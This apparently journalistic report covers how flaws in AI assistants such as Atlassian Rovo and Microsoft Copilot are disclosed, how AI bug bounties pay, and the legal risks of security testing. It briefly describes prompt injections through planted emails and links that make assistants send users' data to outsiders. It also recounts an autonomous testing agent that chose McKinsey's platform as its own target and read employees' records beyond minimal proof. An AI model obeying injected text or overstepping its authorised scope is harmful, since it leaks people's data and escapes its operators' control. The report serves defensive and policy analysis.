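Slack and ServiceNow both responded to reports by saying the behaviour was intended. Atlassian's only known public comment on the Rovo findings is less definite. In a statement published in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, a spokesperson described "a class of attack that affects AI systems across the industry". The spokesperson said the attack works only if a user gives Rovo untrusted content, compared this to phishing, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source.

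The article was about RovoBlast, and the statement does not mention PromptArmor or say whether Atlassian had fixed the flaw PromptArmor found. It says Atlassian was working with customers on protective controls and investing in "additional solutions", which suggests that the company saw more work to do after the July repair.

Other companies' assistants have the same weakness, as Atlassian rightly says, which explains why it is hard to remove but does not make a leak from Rovo acceptable. The comparison with phishing is also imperfect. People can sometimes recognise a phishing link by its unfamiliar address, but the RovoBlast link led to Atlassian's own site, so checking the source would have reassured a careful employee.

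Atlassian's written rules favour the researchers. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that could let an attacker affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. The listed exceptions include missing security headers and some things administrators can do deliberately, but not prompt injection. Atlassian also paid for the RovoBlast report, so it accepted that a leak through an injected instruction could qualify as a vulnerability.

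The Hacker News points out that Rovo stayed within the victim's permissions, so the findings did not show that an attacker could bypass access controls across a whole company. Rovo was meant to read the data, but not to send it to a stranger. A vendor that examines each step separately can find nothing wrong even though the owner's data has been stolen. Reviewers would do better to ask whether someone ended up with data they had no right to.

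A researcher's wording can also cause problems. PromptArmor called its attack zero-click, but The Hacker News objected that the victim still had to expose Rovo to the hostile material and make a request. PromptArmor's narrower point was that Rovo sent the data without asking for separate approval. Such labels affect the severity rating, and an exaggerated label gives a vendor an easy reason to dispute the rest of the report.

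### Why hosted services often get no CVE

The Hacker News searched the US National Vulnerability Database on 8 August and found no CVE for either Rovo flaw. This is common for hosted services. CVEs became useful because administrators needed to know which installed programs to patch. When a vendor repairs a service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so many vendors have seen no reason to publish a CVE. Large vendors usually assign CVEs for their own products, so they often decide whether a flaw gets one.

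Atlassian disclosed flaws in its self-hosted products very differently. *Atlassian Patches 75 Flaws in Data Center and Server Products* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an October bulletin with 176 entries covering 75 separate CVEs. Fourteen of the entries were critical, and all the flaws were in components from other suppliers. Customers had no similar entry to look up for a flaw in Rovo that had let one click expose internal documents.

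BodySnatcher, the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, did get a CVE, but some customers had to install that fix themselves.

In 2024, Microsoft decided to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to do anything. That is why the public record of Copilot's flaws is much better than Rovo's. It probably also explains why SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated critical despite its medium CVSS score, got a CVE. A cloud flaw that Microsoft rates below critical may still get no CVE, so customers have to trust Microsoft's rating, which determines whether they hear about the flaw.

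#### What customers cannot see

Without a CVE or some other notice, a customer may never learn that a flaw existed. Anna's employer, for example, might have used Rovo throughout the winter of 2025. RovoBlast was open for at least 246 days, from the report to the repair, and it isn't publicly known how long it had existed before that. To check whether someone had exploited it, her employer would need to know roughly when to look and what traces to look for. By July, it might have deleted the logs from November.

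Even if the company had kept the logs, the injected requests could look genuine. But an investigator who knows the dates and the general method is much more likely to identify them than one who is unaware of any problem.

Security tools also depend on CVEs. EPSS, which estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited, scores only flaws that have one. The US cyber security agency CISA also requires a CVE before it adds a flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The Hacker News found neither Rovo flaw in that catalogue, but because neither had a CVE, their absence is no evidence that attackers have not used them.

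The missing records also distort comparisons between products. A purchasing department that counts CVEs would find several for Copilot and might conclude that Rovo is safer, but the vendors may just differ in what they publish. Disclosing more can make a vendor look worse, which gives other vendors a reason not to do the same.

Customers can also learn about flaws from bug-bounty reports. Atlassian issues these every quarter, and customers can request one for a particular product and period. Customers can also require vendors by contract to notify them of serious flaws. Neither source gives outsiders a common name for a flaw, so two researchers may have trouble telling whether they have found the same one.

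A CVE does not guarantee a useful explanation. In its advisory for SearchLeak, for example, Microsoft did not mention that the victim had to click a link. For a hosted AI service, the most helpful record would give the dates of exposure, the data an attacker could have reached, whether the vendor had looked for misuse, and how far back its logs went. Vendors could publish all of this after fixing the flaw without describing the attack.

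### Should researchers publish before a fix?

Atlassian asks researchers to give reasonable notice and to wait until the target time for a fix has passed. That time depends on the flaw's severity rating and runs from when Atlassian verifies the flaw. PromptArmor says it heard nothing after receiving the case number, so it could not have known whether the waiting period had begun. If Atlassian verified the flaw quickly and rated it high, the period ended in June. If it rated the flaw medium, PromptArmor published slightly early. If Atlassian never verified the flaw, the period never started, and a researcher who followed the rule literally would have had to wait indefinitely.

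Researchers often set their own deadline to avoid this. A common choice is 90 days from the report, which Google's Project Zero team popularized. Under that rule, PromptArmor should have waited about two more weeks. Varonis could have published on 2 February 2026, over five months before Atlassian fixed RovoBlast. Varonis's bounty report instead stayed private until the fix, and customers had no warning.

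One argument for publishing early is that it puts pressure on the vendor. A company that has not answered a private report may answer customers and journalists. Slack, for example, released its patch in 2024 on the day PromptArmor published. Publication probably helped, although Slack has not explained its timing. Atlassian gave SecurityWeek a statement within days of PromptArmor's post about Rovo, but has not confirmed a fix.

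Customers can also use a warning to protect themselves. Rovo is on by default for Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, so some companies may not have chosen to use it. Varonis says they cannot fully uninstall it, but according to The Hacker News, administrators can block its features for particular apps. Rovo's search and chat remain available on a site as long as any of its Jira products has Rovo enabled. The Hacker News advises companies to narrow Rovo's permissions and connections and not to rely on any single setting. Varonis also advises keeping Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and financial data.

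The main objection is that attackers read the same posts. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Attackers Target Critical Atlassian Vulnerability Within Hours of PoC Publication* that attackers had begun targeting a flaw in Atlassian's self-hosted products within hours of a public demonstration. A detailed post can save an attacker weeks of work. For a prompt injection, the post may include text that someone could copy and use with very little technical skill.

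That case only partly applies to Rovo, which is a hosted service. With self-hosted software, publication can endanger customers even after a fix exists, because some will be slow to install it. The vendor of a hosted service can protect everyone at once, so waiting for the repair before publishing removes most of the danger. Until the repair, every customer is exposed and none can patch the flaw. Hosting therefore gives researchers more reason to wait, but only if the vendor is working on the repair, which a researcher who gets no answer cannot know.

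Keeping a flaw secret also carries risk, since someone else may find it. Varonis and PromptArmor independently found different ways to make Rovo leak data, and AI agents are making such searches easier. The longer a repair takes, the less safe it is to assume that only the researcher and the vendor know about the flaw.

Much of this disagreement is about how much to publish rather than when. Restricting Rovo's access helps customers even if they don't know the exact attack. A researcher could announce that a flaw exists, name the data at risk and the settings that help, and keep the working method private until the vendor fixes the flaw. But a vendor can dismiss a vague warning more easily, and other experts cannot check it. Giving the full evidence to a trusted third party, such as a national cyber security agency, would partly address this.

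The researcher's interests complicate the choice. Security companies gain attention from a dramatic post, and a conference talk has a fixed date. Vendors avoid embarrassment by asking for more time. An agreed deadline with regular updates makes it harder for either side to set the timing for its own convenience. In PromptArmor's case, a short reply from Atlassian with a severity rating and an expected repair date might have been enough to delay publication.

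## What do bug-bounty programmes for AI products pay for?

Atlassian paid Varonis $6,000 for the RovoBlast report through its general bug bounty. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published bounty terms specific to AI. In most cases they pay when an attack could harm someone other than the attacker, and pay nothing to a tester who merely gets a model to say something it shouldn't.

### The published terms

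Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot, which people use with a personal account. The workplace version, which EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected, had its own bounty for only 30 days in early 2026, open only to participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event. Researchers who find flaws in it at other times may still be paid under Microsoft's general policy. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that the company has extended its bounties to all its products.

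Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top tier of products includes the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. Google pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in the top two tiers and $10,000 in the third. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the highest reward to $30,000.

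OpenAI runs two public programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws, such as access beyond a user's permissions, and pays up to $100,000, according to digit.fyi. In July 2024 this programme offered no reward for problems with a model's behaviour, apart from rare awards for academic research. In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of an outsider's text hijacking a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reported a maximum reward of $7,500 for this second programme. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two, so a serious leak might qualify for the Security Bug Bounty's larger rewards.

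Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its policy has no table of rewards, though it mentions $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation.

| Programme | Date of terms | Main scope | Main exclusions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, consumer versions | 20 October 2026 | Flaws of at least moderate severity | Offensive or false content, leaks of the system prompt, injections that affect only the attacker | $100 to $30,000 |
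| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Critical and important flaws, event participants only | Largely the same | $250 to $30,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 2025 | Changes to a victim's account, data leaks, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems in themselves | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | 25 March 2026 | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets | Jailbreaks, forbidden content that causes no real harm | Up to $7,500 |
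| Anthropic's public bounty | 7 May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Not listed |

### A forbidden answer or a leak?

The entries for prompt injection and data leaks in Google's row differ, probably because Google pays for the result of an attack rather than the technique. The difference looks odd because many leaks begin with an injection, and TechRadar even lists prompt injection among the flaws Google pays for. If a planted email makes an assistant end its summary with a joke, Google owes the finder nothing, but the finder can claim a reward if the same email makes the assistant send the user's bank statement to a stranger.

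Google told researchers that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content, and asked them to use the feedback tools in its products. Such reports need details of the model and the conversation, according to SecurityWeek. Separating content problems from security flaws also makes practical sense, because developers can close a leak by changing how the application handles an image or a permission, whereas a tester can reword a jailbreak endlessly and claim a reward for each version. OpenAI similarly looks for a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy when it considers paying for flaws outside its listed categories.

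Suppose a tester called Ben sends in three reports, all from tests on accounts he owns. In the first, he persuaded an assistant to write an obscene limerick. In the second, he got it to print its system prompt. In the third, he sent his second account an email containing a hidden instruction. When he asked the assistant there to summarise his messages, it sent the title of a different email to his server.

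Probably none of the four companies would pay for the limerick. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it excludes. Microsoft and Anthropic accept reports about content through separate channels, so Ben could still tell them about it.

Microsoft would also reject the system prompt. Google and Anthropic probably would too, because Ben obtained no other user's data. OpenAI's response is harder to predict because the company pays for flaws that expose its proprietary information but does not specify whether a system prompt counts. Excluding system prompts is reasonable for a general consumer assistant, but it would suit a company like Bain less well because the system prompt of its Pyxis platform described the firm's report methods.

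The leaked email title is the strongest report. Google would probably treat it as a data leak. Microsoft could class it as information disclosure, worth up to $12,000 if critical, or as server-side request forgery, worth up to $20,000, if one of Microsoft's own servers had passed on the data. Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a report qualifies, so the amount depends on how it classifies the flaw. That classification can be uncertain. SearchLeak disclosed information, but Microsoft filed it as command injection. At the 2026 hacking event, a critical flaw in the workplace Copilot could earn $20,000 as command injection but only $8,000 as information disclosure.

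OpenAI would accept Ben's report only if the attack worked at least half the time. This rule saves reviewers from spending time on attacks they can rarely reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can keep trying a method that works less often. The rule can also exclude a qualifying attack by chance, since an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

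Anthropic's decision would probably depend on how the title leaked. If the application mishandled images, the flaw would be in its code. If the model followed the email's instructions and used a tool it was allowed to use, Anthropic might call that a problem with the model's responses, which its public bounty excludes. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name.

The distinction between content and security is weakest when a false answer does the damage. Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant give Anna the wrong account number for the cleaning firm, and she pays a thief. Her company loses money, although the assistant has leaked no data and has only written a sentence. Microsoft's "inference manipulation" category, with awards of up to $8,000, might cover this, but a reviewer who checked only for leaked data or actions by the assistant could miss it.

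Companies pay for ways to make a model give forbidden answers when those answers could be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. These programmes are more restricted than the public ones. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

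### What the payments reveal

Google received over 140 AI-related reports and paid more than $50,000 in rewards, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (December 2024). About one report in six led to a fix. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek.

Nearly all the increase seems to come from one invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the event brought in more than 70 reports about AI and earned the participants over $400,000. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the programme's first year. The increase therefore seems to reflect Google bringing skilled people together to look for flaws, rather than its AI becoming much less secure in ten months.

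The total a company pays also depends on the reward for each flaw. Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its bounties in 2025, and SecurityWeek reports that the company expects to pay more in 2026, even though rewards for individual flaws in its Chrome browser may fall. ITPro reports that Microsoft paid more than $17 million in a year. Both totals cover far more than AI.

A payment shows that someone found a flaw and the vendor accepted it. A lack of payments is much harder to interpret, because the product may be secure, nobody may have tested it, or the programme's terms may exclude the flaws that testers found. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws months after the special bounty for the workplace Copilot had closed, so that programme could not have paid for them.

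Even a valid report within the scope may earn nothing. Microsoft often declines to pay for types of flaw that it is already trying to fix more broadly. Anthropic warned in May that it would probably close as duplicates many reports about bypassing permission requests in Claude Code, its programming agent, because it was working on a general fix. Both policies make sense for a vendor that does not want to pay repeatedly for reports of the same problem, but they also mean that payments for a type of flaw can stop while the flaw remains.

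### The burden of machine-written reports

Somebody has to check every bug report, including the worthless ones, and AI has made reports very easy to write. The best-documented example of this problem is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Curl is not an AI product, but companies that run AI bounties face the same problem.

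Curl started its bounty in 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* and earlier posts that the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers over $100,000 for them. For years, more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of a flaw in how curl handled a newer web protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, a program developers use to inspect running software. But the function it described did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

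The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report, but thought international payments would create more work and the fee would put off some people with real findings. The team ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping that fewer people would send invented flaws if they couldn't be paid for them.

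The evidence that money caused the problem is mixed. HackerOne, which ran curl's programme, compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties and found that report volumes there had stayed flat or fallen slightly. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it benefits from showing that curl was an exception, but the comparison suggests that rewards alone do not cause a surge in reports. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member described a 600% increase in reports at a project that had never paid for them.

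Reports to curl dropped for a while after the bounty ended, but from about March they returned in greater numbers and were of much better quality. By May the team was receiving more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025. A summary of Stenberg in *High-Quality Chaos* puts the share of real vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%, although nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. At that rate, one report a day means a small team has about one vulnerability a week to fix and explain to the public. Better filtering would have helped against the fake reports of 2025, but it can't remove the work of handling real vulnerabilities.

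AI has also found serious flaws. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that examines open-source software, to find a memory fault in curl that could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time and praises the report.

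The scanner's next report was less impressive. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a November email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the last would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities. Human specialists can have a low yield too. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by then.

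Large companies have also struggled with poor AI-generated reports. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme, which is separate from its AI programme, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). In March, Google had warned about invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused new reports.

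Other programmes expect researchers to do more of the work. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified reports written by AI. Under its October terms, Microsoft pays a tenth of the usual reward for an incomplete report, so one describing a critical flaw worth $30,000 earns $3,000. That gives researchers a strong reason to check their findings, though it could be hard on someone who has found a serious flaw and cannot fully explain it.

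Curl no longer pays rewards for reported flaws. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and repair them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to use those flaws, and the team still handles serious ones in private. The team has also begun to class some far-fetched faults as ordinary bugs rather than minor vulnerabilities. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 when Stenberg posted in November, and a lower number in 2027 could simply reflect the stricter definition.

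## When may an outsider test a company's chatbot?

The terms of a bug bounty can determine whether an outsider's testing is legal or a crime, because anti-hacking laws depend largely on whether the system's owner permitted the access.

Suppose Ben, the tester from the earlier example, wants to look for flaws at the biscuit maker. The company's vulnerability disclosure programme invites tests of its public website, including the customer chatbot, so Ben may test that chatbot. The programme does not list the assistant that staff use, so if he finds a way into it from the chatbot, he does not have permission to test it, even though the same company owns both and he means no harm. Even if the programme listed the staff assistant, he could go too far by reading a hundred employees' messages when one would have proved the flaw.

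Organisations set that last limit in different ways. The US foreign-aid agency MCC tells testers to stop and report as soon as they find exposed nonpublic data, and to purge any copies when they report it. Anthropic allows what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, and expects testers not to extract or delete data.

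Under either rule, Ben should probably stop after the first real message. But companies often reject reports without proof, and an unreliable prompt injection may need many attempts. Ben could test a consumer assistant on his own accounts, but he cannot open an account on a company's internal platform, so any real record he finds there belongs to somebody else. A company that wants outsiders to test such a platform could give them accounts filled with invented data.

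### The United States: a promise from prosecutors

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has, and it lets victims sue. It has no general exception for researchers.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice first directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. CyberScoop treated the policy as current in January 2026.

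Krebs on Security (2022) reported that researchers cannot use the department's policy as a defence in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits. The department can also change the policy without asking Congress, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws.

The department also has not explained how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." A test of whether a planted email can make an assistant leak a file clearly concerns a security flaw, but a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not.

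It can also be hard to tell when access to a chatbot becomes unauthorised. In its comments on the policy, the department stresses technical barriers as well as contractual limits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links other parts of the policy to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. The Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken the Act, because his job entitled him to use that database.

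A password is clearly a barrier, but it is unclear whether a system prompt instructing a model not to reveal a file would also count as one. A user who gets the model to reveal the file has only typed a question into a chatbot that was open to them.

### The United Kingdom: a defence still to come

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, and a good motive is no defence. But the basic offence applies only if the person knew the access was unauthorised, so a tester's honest belief that the company's policy allowed the test can matter a great deal.

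The CyberUp Campaign, which wants the law changed, found in 2020 that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes another researcher, who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. When the researcher raised this with a senior police officer, the officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may well be true, but a company can hardly rely on it when buying insurance or instructing its staff.

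In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected proposed changes to the Act because criminals might use them as a loophole. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, which would protect researchers from conviction if they met certain safeguards. In May 2026 the government put the reform into a planned National Security Bill.

People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence under discussion at that point would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. It would apply only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, a status about 300 people held. They would have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming it was real. Someone who logged in with a default password, as Carroll and Curry did at McHire, would get no protection.

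The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The concern is fair, because an intruder caught halfway can claim to be a researcher. But accreditation is a poor way to tell the two apart. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that tying protection to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act." How much data someone read and how soon they reported the flaw are better evidence of their intentions.

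On 9 December 2026 the government repeated its promise of a legal defence for security testers in a National Cyber Action Plan. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) says the defence would let "cyber security companies" test organisations' security without fear of prosecution. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* points out that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. According to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the government had not yet published the bill, so for now testers have no such defence.

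### The European Union: rules for the report

EU disclosure rules mainly cover how vulnerability reports are handled, and the legality of the testing depends largely on national criminal law. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each member state to appoint a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) as a coordinator that can mediate between a researcher and a vendor, but the directive gives the researcher no immunity.

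British security companies envy Germany, which they count among the countries with less restrictive laws. In August 2026, however, Germany's own computing society published a white paper calling for changes to the criminal law to protect people who find security flaws (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*). Trade secret and copyright laws can also cause trouble for these people.

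Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, which include software, to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. Reports go to ENISA and national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) through a single platform that was running by mid-September, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited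 vulnerabilities*. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that the Act's reporting deadline for a flaw starts only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's discovery therefore does not normally start the deadline. The ReLeak flaws in Copilot would not have met that test on the public evidence, because nobody is known to have exploited them. The Act applies to products that companies sell, so it probably does not cover Lilli, which McKinsey built for its own staff. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, apply from December 2027.

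### What a safe harbour can promise

Companies can remove some of the uncertainty by adopting a safe harbour, a statement that they consider good-faith research authorised and will not take legal action over it. HackerOne (2026) introduced one for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and agrees to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised research.

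The exemption from the terms of service is useful because someone who probes a model's behaviour may violate those terms without gaining unauthorised access to anything. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection afterwards. New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for traditional systems by default, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. A chatbot platform needs both because a tester who starts by questioning the model may go on to find a faulty permission check.

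Adopting a safe harbour does not widen a programme's scope. If the biscuit maker has not listed its staff assistant as in scope, Ben is still not allowed to test it.

A company's promises also bind only itself. Prosecutors can still bring charges, and an employee whose messages Ben read can still complain to a privacy regulator. HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems the adopting company owns or controls, but an assistant like Rovo searches other companies' services. If Ben's test of Rovo brings back a file from SharePoint, Atlassian's permission does not bind Microsoft or the customer who owns the file.

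Even the promised support may be modest. IBM (2025) promises only to make the authorisation known if a third party sues. That could still help a defendant, because authorisation is the central question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. GitHub treats research within its policy as "authorized" under that Act and promises not to notify the police about accidental or good-faith violations.

HackerOne argues that clear authorisation may help a company distinguish a tester's access from a data breach that it would have to report under some privacy laws.

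Researchers who study AI models have asked for broader protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers' policies. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often blocked safety research with restrictive terms or suspended researchers who reported flaws. Longpre's group therefore proposed both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, because a researcher without an account has to stop working even if nobody sues. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) similarly argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research.

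*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws and disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection. It also proposed a system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect, which would help when several products share a flaw. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbour follows.

These proposals fit public models better than company platforms. A researcher who asks a public model for dangerous instructions sees a response to their own request, while one who gets into a company's platform may see other people's messages. The company has duties to those people and cannot waive their rights by inviting testers. It can reasonably give researchers wide freedom to test the model while strictly limiting what data they read.

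### Was the Lilli test authorised?

CodeWall writes that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target and cited the firm's public disclosure policy "to keep within guardrails". McKinsey runs its disclosure programme through HackerOne. DHInsights describes the test as part of that programme. It also writes that the programme covers "designated" systems, but does not show that McKinsey had designated Lilli.

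In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian notes that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting confirms that Lilli was in scope. He writes that a disclosure policy "is not blanket authorization to enumerate a production database." None of these accounts quotes the scope, so it is unclear whether CodeWall had permission.

If Lilli was in scope, CodeWall was allowed to look for flaws but may still have gone too far. A rule like MCC's would have required the agent to stop when the first live data appeared. It went on to document 27 findings and read employees' search histories. A count of the exposed records would have shown how serious the problem was, although CodeWall can point out that McKinsey asked for detailed evidence and that one employee's identifier would not have shown this.

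If Lilli was out of scope, the fact that CodeWall reported its findings promptly would count in its favour but would not amount to permission. US federal prosecutors might still have declined to charge it, because the 2022 policy depends on good faith, not on which systems a company lists as open to testing. They would have had to consider whether a test that also served as advertising was "solely" for security. But many researchers work for companies that sell something, so a strict reading of that word would exclude a large part of the profession.

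CodeWall is based in London, so it may also be subject to British law, which offers no such protection. A prosecutor would have to prove that CodeWall knew it lacked authorisation, and a sincere misreading of McKinsey's policy might raise doubt about that.

McKinsey seems not to have wanted a dispute. Price says it cooperated over CodeWall's post, and no legal action has become public. But that cooperation did not amount to prior permission, and another company might have called the police.

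### Who answers for an agent that proposes its own target?

CodeWall predicts that agents choosing and attacking targets on their own will become "the new normal". Kiledjian thinks this raises serious questions about control, authorisation and liability, and should be scrutinised rather than celebrated.

The accounts differ on how independent the agent was. According to DHInsights, Price described the operation as autonomous from the choice of target to the final report. In its own post, CodeWall writes that the agent "suggested" McKinsey and that "we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it." If that is right, a person accepted the agent's suggestion and started the test of Lilli, and is as responsible for it as if a colleague had made the suggestion. That person was almost certainly Price, who was CodeWall's only employee at the time.

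An agent that attacks a target nobody has approved is a harder case. A program cannot stand trial or pay damages, so any responsibility would still fall on people or companies, but a crime could be difficult to prove. The British offence requires knowledge, and an operator who was asleep when the agent chose its target might truthfully deny having any. A victim might have more success suing for carelessness, because someone who lets an agent attack whatever it selects can foresee that it will eventually select a system it has no permission to touch.

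An agent can also misunderstand a policy. Companies write these documents for human readers, listing systems and making exceptions for other people's data. An agent that treats the existence of a policy as permission to test ignores those limits.

Rules for AI agents that test security are only beginning to appear. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by a project that develops an AI testing tool, describes an update to HackerOne's conduct rules as the first major response to these agents by a bounty platform. The British proposal reported in May would have required accredited people to conduct tests personally, and The Record found that it did not address whether an AI agent's work could qualify.

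Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need automated testing "at machine speed" because attackers already use AI to find flaws faster than people can assess them. This is a good reason to let researchers use agents, but speed also makes mistakes larger. An agent that finds an open database may read thousands of records before anyone looks at the screen, while a person can pause at the first one.

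Operators can limit this with ordinary software, such as a list of permitted addresses that the agent cannot change and a rule that stops it when personal data appears. A person should read the programme's scope before adding an address to the list. For Lilli, this check would probably have taken a few minutes, and it would have given CodeWall a record of why it believed the platform was in scope.
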